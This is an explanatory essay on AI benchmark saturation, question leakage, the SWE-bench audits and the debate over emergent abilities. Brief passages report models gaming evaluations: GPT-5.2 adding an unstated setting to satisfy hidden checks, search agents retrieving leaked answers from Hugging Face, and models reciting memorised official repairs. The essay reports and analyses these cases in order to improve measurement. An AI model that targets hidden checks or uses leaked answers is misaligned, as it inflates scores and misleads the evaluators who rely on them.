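Leading models passed 90% on BIG-bench Hard in less than three years. On its successor, BIG-bench Extra Hard, the best average was 54%.

Around the release of Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which attempted only the text questions. The highest score Artificial Analysis now lists is 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5. This is well short of saturation. If experts would dispute about 15% of the official answers, as the organizers estimated, a model that knew everything would score about 85%.

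Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam anyway on 27 October 2026, substituting HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same organizers. Its methodology page now lists the original under "Legacy Evaluations". Claude Opus 5.5 leads on the new set with 68%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. The two models tie at 78% on reasoning, so the whole gap comes from knowledge, where Opus scores 58% and Astra 50%.

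These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Besides the corrections and the new balance of subjects, 27.2% of the 1,000 questions include an image, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, compared with about 10% of the original exam, according to Epoch AI. A rise from 55.5% to 68% could come from better models, better answer keys or a different mix of questions.

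Scores on FrontierMath rose faster than informed people expected. The writer Benjamin Todd recalls in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that he predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September, a score that would hardly have been possible before Epoch AI's corrections in June.

The newest collaborative benchmarks still have room at the top. These were the best scores in the October index:

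| Benchmark | Items | Best model | Score | Standard error from the choice of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | About 1.5 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% | Up to 6 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | GPT-6 Astra | 63% | Up to 6 points |

The organizers of the science edition of Terminal-Bench asked for tasks that the best models would solve 10–20% of the time. One model has scored 63%, which suggests that the benchmark may not stay useful for long. For now, though, its small size is a bigger problem than saturation. Opus 5.5 scores 59%, and with only 70 tasks, that 4-point gap is a difference of about three tasks.

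### Ways to spread the scores out again

Organizers can drop the items that every leading model solves. The second version of CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, had 70 questions. Artificial Analysis uses 40 of them, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both also solved the other 30, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set.

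The gap grows from 6 points to 11, but the two models are no easier to tell apart, because the margin of error grows by the same factor. Dropping questions that both models always answer correctly saves money and makes the scores look less saturated, but it doesn't change how many more questions one model solves than the other. To learn more about which model is better, testers need new questions that at least one model sometimes gets wrong, or more attempts at existing questions of that kind.

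A stricter scoring rule can add information without new questions. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models were within 2 points of one another on a single try but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% under the strict rule that Kelly and colleagues used. With 136 families of questions, that range is wide enough to separate the top of the group from the bottom. The strict rule needs four times as many runs, but this is usually cheaper than writing a new exam. However, it measures consistency, which is not quite the same as the ability to solve harder problems.

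Replacing tests altogether spreads the scores. The best openly available model (counting one that its developer had not yet released) trailed the leader by 3 points in the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index and by 12 in the October version. Harder tests probably explain at least part of the change, because the gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which Artificial Analysis marks as private. Some of the change could also come from leaked questions that had been helping the open models, because Artificial Analysis raised the share of the index with private questions or answers to 60%.

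This kind of turnover has become routine. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes an earlier version of the index that dropped MMLU-Pro, the AIME mathematics competition and a coding test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the science test GPQA Diamond as saturated.

### METR's longer tasks

METR has run into the same ceiling with tasks much longer than exam questions. It measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate this well, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, including plenty that the model fails. Even the enlarged collection in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do.

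The effect on the estimates was large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval is 12 times the bottom. According to one account, METR's original graph showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, the interval would span more than a year of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that many of the human completion times for the longest tasks are guesses rather than measurements.

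METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents results on abilities that could speed up AI research and concludes that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

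In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results help show what current models lack, but a task that every model fails is no better for distinguishing between models than one that every model passes. If one model's designs were nearly useful and another's were hopeless, a count of useful designs would be zero for both. Graders could record finer differences, but they may disagree about how close a bad design came to being useful.

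This difficulty especially affects open calls, which usually accept only tasks that a program can grade. Automatic grading lets organizers assess hundreds of contributed tasks with little effort. Newsroom America notes that it has also helped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, drive much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the solutions. Developers can therefore train models on tasks much like those in these collections, which are likely to saturate before tasks that are harder to check.

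Making the tasks longer is expensive even when a program can grade them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Two human attempts at each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, over twice the total prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam. That estimate doesn't include the cost of writing the tasks.

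### How answers reach a model

Benchmark questions leak most directly through the training text. Language models learn from enormous collections of web pages and code, which can include public benchmarks. BIG-bench contributors submitted their tasks on GitHub, where anyone could copy them. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that portions of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the model's training data. It therefore left the whole benchmark, all 204 tasks, out of the reported results.

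Material about the questions can also give them away. People post solutions, translate datasets, copy questions into new benchmarks and quote them to criticize them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a software repair task whose hidden checks required a setting called "edit_only", which the instructions never mentioned. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the software's release notes and added it in anticipation of the hidden checks. Removing every copy of the benchmark from the training data would not have prevented this, because the release notes are ordinary documentation.

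The third route needs no training, since a model with web search can find the answers during the test. Before publishing Humanity's Last Exam, its organizers used search-equipped models from OpenAI and Perplexity to look for questions whose answers were easy to find. They removed those questions and, according to Scale AI, replaced some from a backup pool. The check could only cover what was online at the time, and publishing the exam then put the official answers online too.

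*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han et al., 2025) examines search agents on Humanity's Last Exam and two other tests. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the dataset, with its answers, on Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. A loss of that size on 3% of a test changes the total score by less than half a percentage point, so this was a minor problem for those agents. Agents that search more persistently could find more leaked answers, and blocking one site doesn't remove copies on others.

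### The arithmetic of leaked items

If a model has memorised a share f of the items and would get a share a of them right without help, its expected score is

score = f + (1 − f)a

A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorised the answers to a fifth of the items scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. This assumes that the memorised items are no easier or harder than the rest.

The 8 extra points are f(1 − a), so weak models gain the most. With the same fifth memorised, a model with a true accuracy of 30% scores 44%, while one with a true accuracy of 90% scores only 92%. Equal exposure therefore narrows the gaps between models' scores. If some models have memorised more items than others, the scores can also rank them in the wrong order. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorised 30% of the items scores 72%, which puts it above a model with a true accuracy of 70%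 that has memorised none.

Adding public items doesn't correct an inflated score if the same share of them ends up in developers' training data. With 100 items, the 95% interval around the score of 68% runs from about 59% to 77%, which includes the true score of 60%. With 2,500 items, the interval narrows to between 66% and 70% and no longer includes the true score.

Adding new questions helps briefly. If organizers add 500 new questions to 2,000 old ones, a fifth of which the model has memorised, the memorised share drops to 16% and the bias to 6.4 points. But the next generation of models may train on the new questions too. Reporting the score on the 500 new questions separately would remove the bias for the current generation, but that score would have a wider margin of error.

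### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is the best-documented recent case of how saturation, bad items and leaked answers combine, though it is not a collaborative benchmark. It gives a model a bug report from one of 12 public software projects, along with the code from before the fix, and tests the model's repair. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 of the tasks, and in 2024 released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

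By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six engineers independently review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the tests required a particular implementation, such as an unstated function name, and so failed other correct repairs.

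That is 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If correct solutions to these tasks always failed the tests, a model without inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for about 6 points on the 500-task benchmark.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorised answers by having GPT-5 question them. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task and its official repair, and allowed it 15 turns to draw out details that GPT-5 had not itself supplied. One language model judged how much new information appeared, and another checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three tested models reproduced details of some tasks. Opus quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini produced an official repair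 when given little more than the task's identification number.

The experiment shows that models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say what share of the 500 each model remembered, so nobody can use the formula above to calculate a corrected score. OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now has a "Flawed" label at the top.

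OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, after its probing found fewer and milder signs of memorisation there. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

The two figures can both be right because models can pass some broken tasks. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 70%. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the fault reviewers cited most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. Models may also have guessed or remembered some unstated requirements. A score of 80.3% could therefore count some incorrect repairs as passes and some correct ones as failures. Correcting only the overly strict tests would raise scores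 but leave the undeserved passes in place.

### Canary strings

The easiest defence is a canary string, a unique random code that organizers put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. If a trained model can reproduce the code, they know the filter missed something. BIG-bench made the practice well known.

Adding a canary string takes an open project very little effort, but it works only if developers look for the code and copies of the questions keep it. *BIG-Bench Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes getting the base version of GPT-4 to write out BIG-bench's code. This proves that the model's training data included the code, but it doesn't by itself prove that the data included the tasks, because people also quote the code when they discuss canary strings. OpenAI's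 own disclosure is better evidence that GPT-4 was trained on the tasks.

A recitation test is also uninformative when the model can't recite the code. The model may have learned answers from a forum where nobody pasted the code, and a search agent can read a page whether or not it contains one. OpenAI suggests password-protecting benchmark files as well, which keeps out automatic crawlers while letting people read the questions. Anyone with the password can still post a copy.

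### Private questions

Keeping questions secret blocks more of the ways they can leak into training data. It also lets organizers detect leaks, which is the purpose of the private set for Humanity's Last Exam. If organizers randomly split a single pool of questions into public and private sets, memorizing the public questions should raise only the public score.

The private set has to be fairly large. Suppose a model scores 68% on 2,500 public questions and 60% on the private ones. With 500 private questions, the gap is more than three standard errors, which is strong evidence of a problem. With 100, it is only 1.6 standard errors, and chance could easily produce it. Organizers must also divide the questions at random. If they hold back their best questions, or the ones that arrived late, the private set may simply be harder.

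Keeping questions secret removes much of what makes an open project attractive. Readers can't report wrong answers in questions they can't see, and Humanity's Last Exam relied on such reports to fix errors. The organizers would have to pay for that checking. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, five engineers reviewed each of 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Contributors also can't show their questions to colleagues or employers. Outsiders have to trust whoever runs the test, which is harder if that organization also sells services to the developers.

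To test a commercial model on private questions, testers normally send them to the developer's servers and must rely on the developer not to keep them for training. Testers don't have to send the official answers, but a developer who had collected the questions could pay experts to solve them.

Kelly and colleagues released about 20% of the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* and withheld the rest. Readers can judge from the public prompts whether the questions are fair, while most of the score comes from questions that are not online. An open project could do the same if its contributors accepted that most of their work would stay private.

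### New questions and rewritten ones

Organizers can instead keep replacing the questions. HLE-Rolling, a version of Humanity's Last Exam that continuously accepts new contributions, started in October 2025, according to a report by the company IntuitionLabs. The call for Terminal-Bench 3.0 went out in March 2026, and by October Artificial Analysis was using version 4.0.

A rolling test addresses both saturation and contamination, but organizers must keep recruiting contributors, reviewing questions and checking answers for as long as it runs. Contributors may lose interest once the initial publicity and prizes are gone. Scores from different versions also aren't directly comparable. If the best model scores 50% in spring and 45% in autumn, the newer questions may be harder. To compare the two versions, organizers need to run some of the same models on both, or keep some old questions in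 the new version and accept the risk that those have leaked.

A new question is a fair test only for models trained before it appeared. Questions written in March can test a model from January, but a model from June may have been trained on them. Comparing the two fairly would require questions newer than both, so organizers would have to rerun the older model each time, but companies eventually withdraw old models.

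Rewriting questions takes less work in some subjects. A generator can change the numbers in an arithmetic problem or the names in a logic puzzle and compute the new answer. The model in the earlier example would score 68% on the original items and 60% on equally difficult rewrites, which would show that 8 points came from memory. The model might also have learned a general method from the leaked solutions, and that would raise its score on the rewrites too. This seems right, since we would also credit a student for learning a method from last year's exam.

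However, the rewrites must be as difficult as the originals, and even small changes can alter the difficulty. As the AIME example showed, replacing convenient numbers with awkward ones makes a problem harder for reasons unrelated to memorization. Organizers can compare the difficulty of the two versions by giving both to people who have seen neither, or to a model trained before the originals were published.

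Many contributed questions can't be rewritten. About 80% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam require an exact answer, often a single fact that only a few specialists know. A contributor could change a question about one bird's tendons to ask about another bird's, but that would be a new question, and someone who had studied that bird would have to answer it.

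## Sudden jumps in ability as models grow

BIG-bench's organizers hoped to use smaller models to forecast how larger ones would perform, but on dozens of tasks those forecasts would have failed. On these tasks, every model up to a certain size did about as well as guessing, and the next larger one did much better. How much this matters for forecasting depends on whether the jumps come from the models or from how people choose and score tasks.

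### Which tasks jumped

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if scores stay near chance up to some model size and are well above chance in larger models. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists the known cases. Of these, 67 are BIG-bench tasks and 51 are MMLU subjects. The rest are 7 individual tests and 12 techniques, such as writing out intermediate steps, that help only if a model is large enough.

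For the BIG-bench cases, two members of Wei's team looked at the results for 210 tasks and sorted them by hand:

| Pattern as models grow | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Near chance, then well above it | 67 |
| Steady improvement | 58 |
| Near chance at every size | 45 |
| Anything else, such as noisy results or scores that fall with size | 40 |

Wei's team used no numerical rule to classify the tasks, reasoning that any cutoff would also be subjective, so people can disagree about the same curve. The team listed a periodic table task under steady improvement, but a later paper uses that task's published curve as an example of emergence. The counts also depend on how contributors divided their work into tasks. For example, five of the 58 steadily improving tasks are versions of "simple arithmetic".

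Large gaps between model sizes also make a gradual rise in scores indistinguishable from a sudden jump. GPT-3 had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and PaLM came in only three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion). In 54 of the 67 cases, the first model to beat chance was about eight or more times as large as the next one down in its family. On another three tasks, the smallest PaLM was the first model to beat chance, although GPT-3 had failed them at 20 times the size. Those gains must come from something other than size, such as better training data.

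### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a few digits. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

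P(whole answer right) = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

An improvement from 50% to 80% per token adds only 11 points to the score for whole answers, while an improvement from 90% to 99% adds 55. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout. (Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern resembles the published curves.)

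To connect this with model size, they assume that a model's loss per token falls as a power of its number of parameters, N. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. The formula becomes

P(whole answer right) = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

where c and α are constants and α is negative. It has the same form as the curve that Krajewski's team fitted to benchmark scores.

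The formula also shows that, on a logarithmic scale of size, a longer answer moves the curve toward larger models but does not make it steeper. Suppose that making a model ten times larger halves its loss per token. A model then has to be about 2,000 times larger to reach a given accuracy on ten-token answers than on one-token answers, but for both lengths, accuracy climbs from 1% to 50% over the same 540-fold increase in size. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore explain why small models seem to have no ability, but it can explain a leap between two neighboring sizes only if the loss on that task falls quickly or the sizes are far apart.

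Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four versions of GPT-3, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy on whole answers jumped as the models grew, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. A short test can easily miss such low accuracy, since a model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time. But large gaps between model sizes weaken the evidence for smoothness as well as the evidence for jumps, and the largest of the four models was 26 times the size of the next.

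They then examined BIG-bench. Only four of its 39 preferred metrics appeared in the hand-labeled cases of emergence, and two accounted for more than 92% of those cases. One gives a point for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives a point if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. The 92% would be weaker evidence that the choice of metric explains the jumps if a similar share of the steadily improving tasks used the same two metrics, which are the obvious choices for short-answer and multiple-choice questions.

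Rescoring the same outputs gives more direct evidence. On several multiple-choice tasks, Google's LaMDA models seemed to gain an ability suddenly, but the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. For example, if three models of increasing size give the correct one of two options a probability of 30%, 45% and 55%, marking only their top choice gives scores of 0, 0 and 1, while their squared errors fall more evenly, from 0.49 to 0.30 to 0.20.

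Schaeffer and colleagues produced such jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct photographs, and the error shrank steadily as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the known ones. The preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but the published version calls it possibly responsible for some of them.

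### What smoother scores leave out

People often need an answer that is entirely correct. If the correct sum is 5,321 and a model writes 9,321, it has three of the four digits right but is off by 4,000. A program with one wrong character may not run. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, the jump in fully correct answers is the relevant fact, even if partial-credit scores would have risen smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* leaves open whether an ability that jumps on one metric and rises smoothly on another should count as emergent.

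A smooth measure would still help forecasters if they could use it to predict when models would start getting whole answers right. Wei's team looked for one and found that, on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's accuracy jumped, its loss had been improving at sizes where its accuracy was still near chance. But they could not use the loss to predict the size at which accuracy would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar point to Quanta Magazine about the work of Schaeffer's team, saying that it doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when.

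A smooth measure can also improve when a model has learned nothing about the question. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100%. Its average Brier score is 1.5, where 0 is perfect. If it learns to give every option 25%, its score improves to 0.75. Wei's team found something similar with LaMDA on three multiple-choice tasks. Larger models gave less extreme probabilities, which lowered the loss for the right and wrong options together. The two losses separated only past a certain size, and accuracy rose at that point. At least part of the smooth early improvement on these tasks therefore came from reduced overconfidence, not the beginnings of the ability.

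Wei and colleagues also tried metrics with partial credit on three tasks where models write their answers, and the jumps remained. But a metric can give partial credit and still produce jumps, which weakens this evidence. Two of the metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, compare a model's wording with a reference answer, and BLEU drops to zero if no run of four words matches. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, a small rise in errors per token made both scores fall sharply.

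### Thresholds in training loss

A better test would use measures that cannot improve through calibration alone, and would separate a model's size from how much it has learned. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by training loss, which is a model's average error in predicting each token of the training text. A small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a larger one trained briefly.

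Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on 12 test sets. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, every model performed at chance until its loss reached about 2.2, then scores began to climb. The same threshold appeared on two of these four sets, both academic exams, when they measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option. That probability is continuous, and a model cannot raise its average above chance just by becoming less confident.

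This is good evidence that some abilities have a threshold, but not that they appear suddenly, since scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. The four sets are also not four independent cases, because two are exams in English and Chinese, and two are the same mathematical word problems in both languages. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens, so other developers can't use it to infer their own model's abilities from its loss.

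Du's team therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher training loss but present in models with lower loss. Unlike a definition based on size, this accounts for small models that overtake larger ones after better or longer training. Finding the threshold still requires training a model past it.

A model can be too small to solve some tasks, whichever metric is used to score them. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. But the problem was designed to have this limit, and few contributed tasks have a proof of how many layers they need.

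### Jumps that come from the collection

Even with a good metric, the way people search a large collection, average its scores and select its items can create or hide jumps.

Searching many tasks turns up some jumps by luck. If noise makes 5% of tasks look sudden, a search of 200 tasks will find about ten such jumps. Luck at that rate would explain only about a seventh of the 67 on Wei's list. But luck is likely to produce some of the most striking cases, particularly on tasks with few questions. BIG-bench's Logical Arguments task has 32 questions, so chance alone gives its scores a standard error of up to 9 points.

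Trying several metrics and model families gives more chances for a jump to appear by luck. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten families, which multiply to about 88,000 combinations, although their paper gives the total as about a million. The real number is much smaller because most metrics don't apply to most tasks, but anyone who reports only the best-looking curves has still picked them from a great many. A simple safeguard is to require a jump on the same task in two families. If the noise in each family were independent, about one task in 400 would pass by luck, but the families answer the same questions, so they share some of the noise.

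Searching by subject has the same problem. Contributors tagged their tasks with keywords, and Wei's team found the highest shares of emergent tasks under analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic had a fairly low share, although it supplied the most famous examples. Since about a third of all tasks were labeled emergent, a keyword with five tasks has a 4% chance of having at least four emergent ones by luck. Among 50 such keywords, about two would. Wei's team sensibly concluded that there was no clear trend.

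Averaging across tasks has the opposite effect and hides jumps. For example, 200 tasks could each jump from 0% to 100% at a different model size. If those sizes were spread evenly between 100 million and a trillion parameters on a logarithmic scale, each doubling in size would add about 15 solved tasks and raise the average by 7.5 points. The average would rise in a straight line on that scale, even though no task improved gradually. A smooth average for BIG-bench is therefore not evidence against emergence on its tasks.

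The same applies within a task, because its score is an average over items. Krajewski and colleagues note that a benchmark's curve depends on its mix of examples. Whether an ability looks emergent may therefore depend on how similar the task's items are. If a contributor writes 250 near-copies of one problem, the score will tend to jump, because models become able to solve all the items at about the same model size. If the problems are varied but on the same subject, the score will tend to rise gradually.

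Filtering out questions that an existing model can solve makes jumps almost inevitable. Suppose five models of increasing size solve 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 of 100 questions, and each solves everything that the smaller ones do. If organizers keep only the questions that the fourth model failed, 40 remain. The first four models now score 0% and the fifth scores 25%, so steady progress looks like a flat line with a jump at the end.

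BIG-bench's organizers devised a score for finding such jumps, which Schaeffer's team also used:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared step)

A step is the change in result from one model size to the next, and the emergence score is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. Before filtering, the five models have a range of 40 points and steps of 10, so the score is 4. After filtering, three of the four steps are zero, so the median step is also zero, and dividing by it makes the score infinite.

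TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people would answer with a common misconception, shows how this can happen. Its makers selected questions that GPT-3 models got wrong, and no GPT-3 model did better than chance. DeepMind's Gopher models also stayed near chance until the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 points above it. Wei's list counts this as an emergent ability. But the way the questions were selected held the earlier scores down, and the next-largest Gopher had only 7 billion parameters. In BIG-bench's own TruthfulQA task, Wei's team found scores that were better than chance and unrelated to model size.

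The same caution applies to Humanity's Last Exam. Its organizers removed nearly every question that leading models could answer, so the first large gains had to start near zero, whether the underlying progress was sudden or steady.

### Luck in training

Nearly all these curves use one training run at each model size. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that sets the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if researchers repeated each run with many seeds.

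Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with few models between those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result, which a single run is likely to resemble, jumped from failure to success.

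A gradual change can look sudden. Suppose the chance that a training run succeeds is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing model sizes. A laboratory that trains one model at each size has a 71% chance of seeing one clean switch from failure to success. The chance that this switch comes at the second size is 15%, at the third 34% and at the fourth 23%. Laboratories could therefore report different thresholds, even though the ability is already possible at the smallest size.

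In the addition experiment, there was a real and abrupt minimum of three layers. All the models with one or two layers failed, and some with three succeeded. But most runs didn't succeed until the models were considerably larger, so a curve based on one run per size would have put the minimum too high.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the clusters. Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the results still formed two groups. This kind of evidence is better than a jump in an average because it compares models of the same size trained on the same data.

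Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU the team took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset part of their final layers at random and trained them further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each setting. With 10% MMLU questions, the smaller model's scores split into two groups, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. All 80 versions of the larger model scored around 25% or higher. Random guessing scores 25%, so the lower group mainly lacked the ability to answer with one of the four letters. The experiment shows that models can learn an answer format suddenly and partly by chance, but it is much weaker evidence that they acquire knowledge of law or medicine that way.

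Format alone may not explain the MMLU threshold that Du's team found, though. Scores on a reading test they used, which has a very similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start. The team suspects that the difference lies in how hard the questions are.

### What changes inside a model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the internal change behind such jumps. They used Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size.

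In one test, a model sees a sequence of numbers and then most of the same sequence again, and must supply the next number. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a single run of 143,000 training steps, the probability the model gave to the correct number stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies, which are at most 1,000 steps apart. Because the test measures a probability, the jump does not come from marking answers right or wrong.

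The jump coincided with a change in attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of influence. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly over the earlier tokens. Afterwards, one head focused on the previous token and another on the number to copy.

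To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the copy of the model from just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from just after. This recovered most of the improvement without further training. The same approach worked on three other tasks, including one in which the model must identify who receives something in a sentence. The team also trained small transformers on an artificial puzzle whose correct attention pattern they knew. These models normally improved in sudden steps, but nudging their attention toward the correct pattern made them learn smoothly and almost at once.

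This is the best explanation so far of why an ability might appear suddenly at an unpredictable time. A pattern that depends on a few tokens out of many is hard to find, and it is of little use until the model has learned most of it. Larger models have more heads, which made learning faster in the artificial puzzles. But the language tasks were very simple, the team mainly tested each one with a single prompt, and the largest model was tiny by current standards. We don't yet know whether something similar happens when a leading model learns to debug software. Debugging probably draws on many patterns, and if the model learns them at different times, its overall improvement could again be smooth.

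### Predicting a jump

Sudden jumps can be predictable if related results are available. When Ye and colleagues hid BIG-bench records at random and predicted them from the rest, their predictions explained 94% of the variation on tasks that Wei's team had labeled emergent, compared with 95% on other tasks. Modified arithmetic, a standard example of emergence, was one of the most predictable. Their explanation is that the remaining records included the same jump in other model families or with other numbers of worked examples in the prompt, so it could be predicted from them.

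That helps fill gaps in a table of results, but it doesn't help predict what a model larger than any yet tested will do. Ye's team expected jumps to remain hard to predict from a task description alone, and their predictor did poorly when they withheld every result for the largest PaLM.

Extrapolation to larger models works better when smaller ones already score above chance. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to results at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their method therefore has no data to fit for a task on which every existing model scores at chance. Of the 12 benchmarks they tested, the average error was largest, at 5.6 points, on GSM8K, the set of mathematical word problems on which Du's team had found a threshold.

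Models can also start succeeding at a task after their scores have stayed flat across many sizes. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought the model's basic design might be to blame and suggested trying another. PaLM later succeeded with essentially the same design at 540 billion parameters. In 2022, Wei's team labeled BIG-bench's Navigate task as flat at every model size. The task was included in BIG-bench Hard, and within three years leading models were scoring above 90% on that benchmark.

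### Claims a collection can support

Results from a collection like BIG-bench can show that, under a particular scoring rule, one family of models scored near chance on a task up to a certain size and well above chance at the next size tested. If the pattern recurs in other model families and on new questions, it is probably not noise. Comparing metrics can then show whether the models were getting closer to the right answers before their scores jumped.

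The collection can't show how common emergence is among abilities in general. The 67 tasks on Wei's list are 32% of those the team examined, but contributors decided which tasks to write and how to divide them. A different call for tasks could have produced a share of 10% or 60% with the same models. With one run per size, the results also can't establish the smallest model that could learn a task.

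To test for real jumps, researchers should choose the tasks and define a jump before seeing any results, and set aside half the questions to check what they find in the other half. They should not apply any filter based on the models they plan to test. Each task needs enough questions to detect rare successes. With 1,000 questions, a model that is right 1% of the time has almost no chance of scoring zero. They should report the share of answers that are entirely correct, the probability of each correct token and, for multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct option relative to the others.

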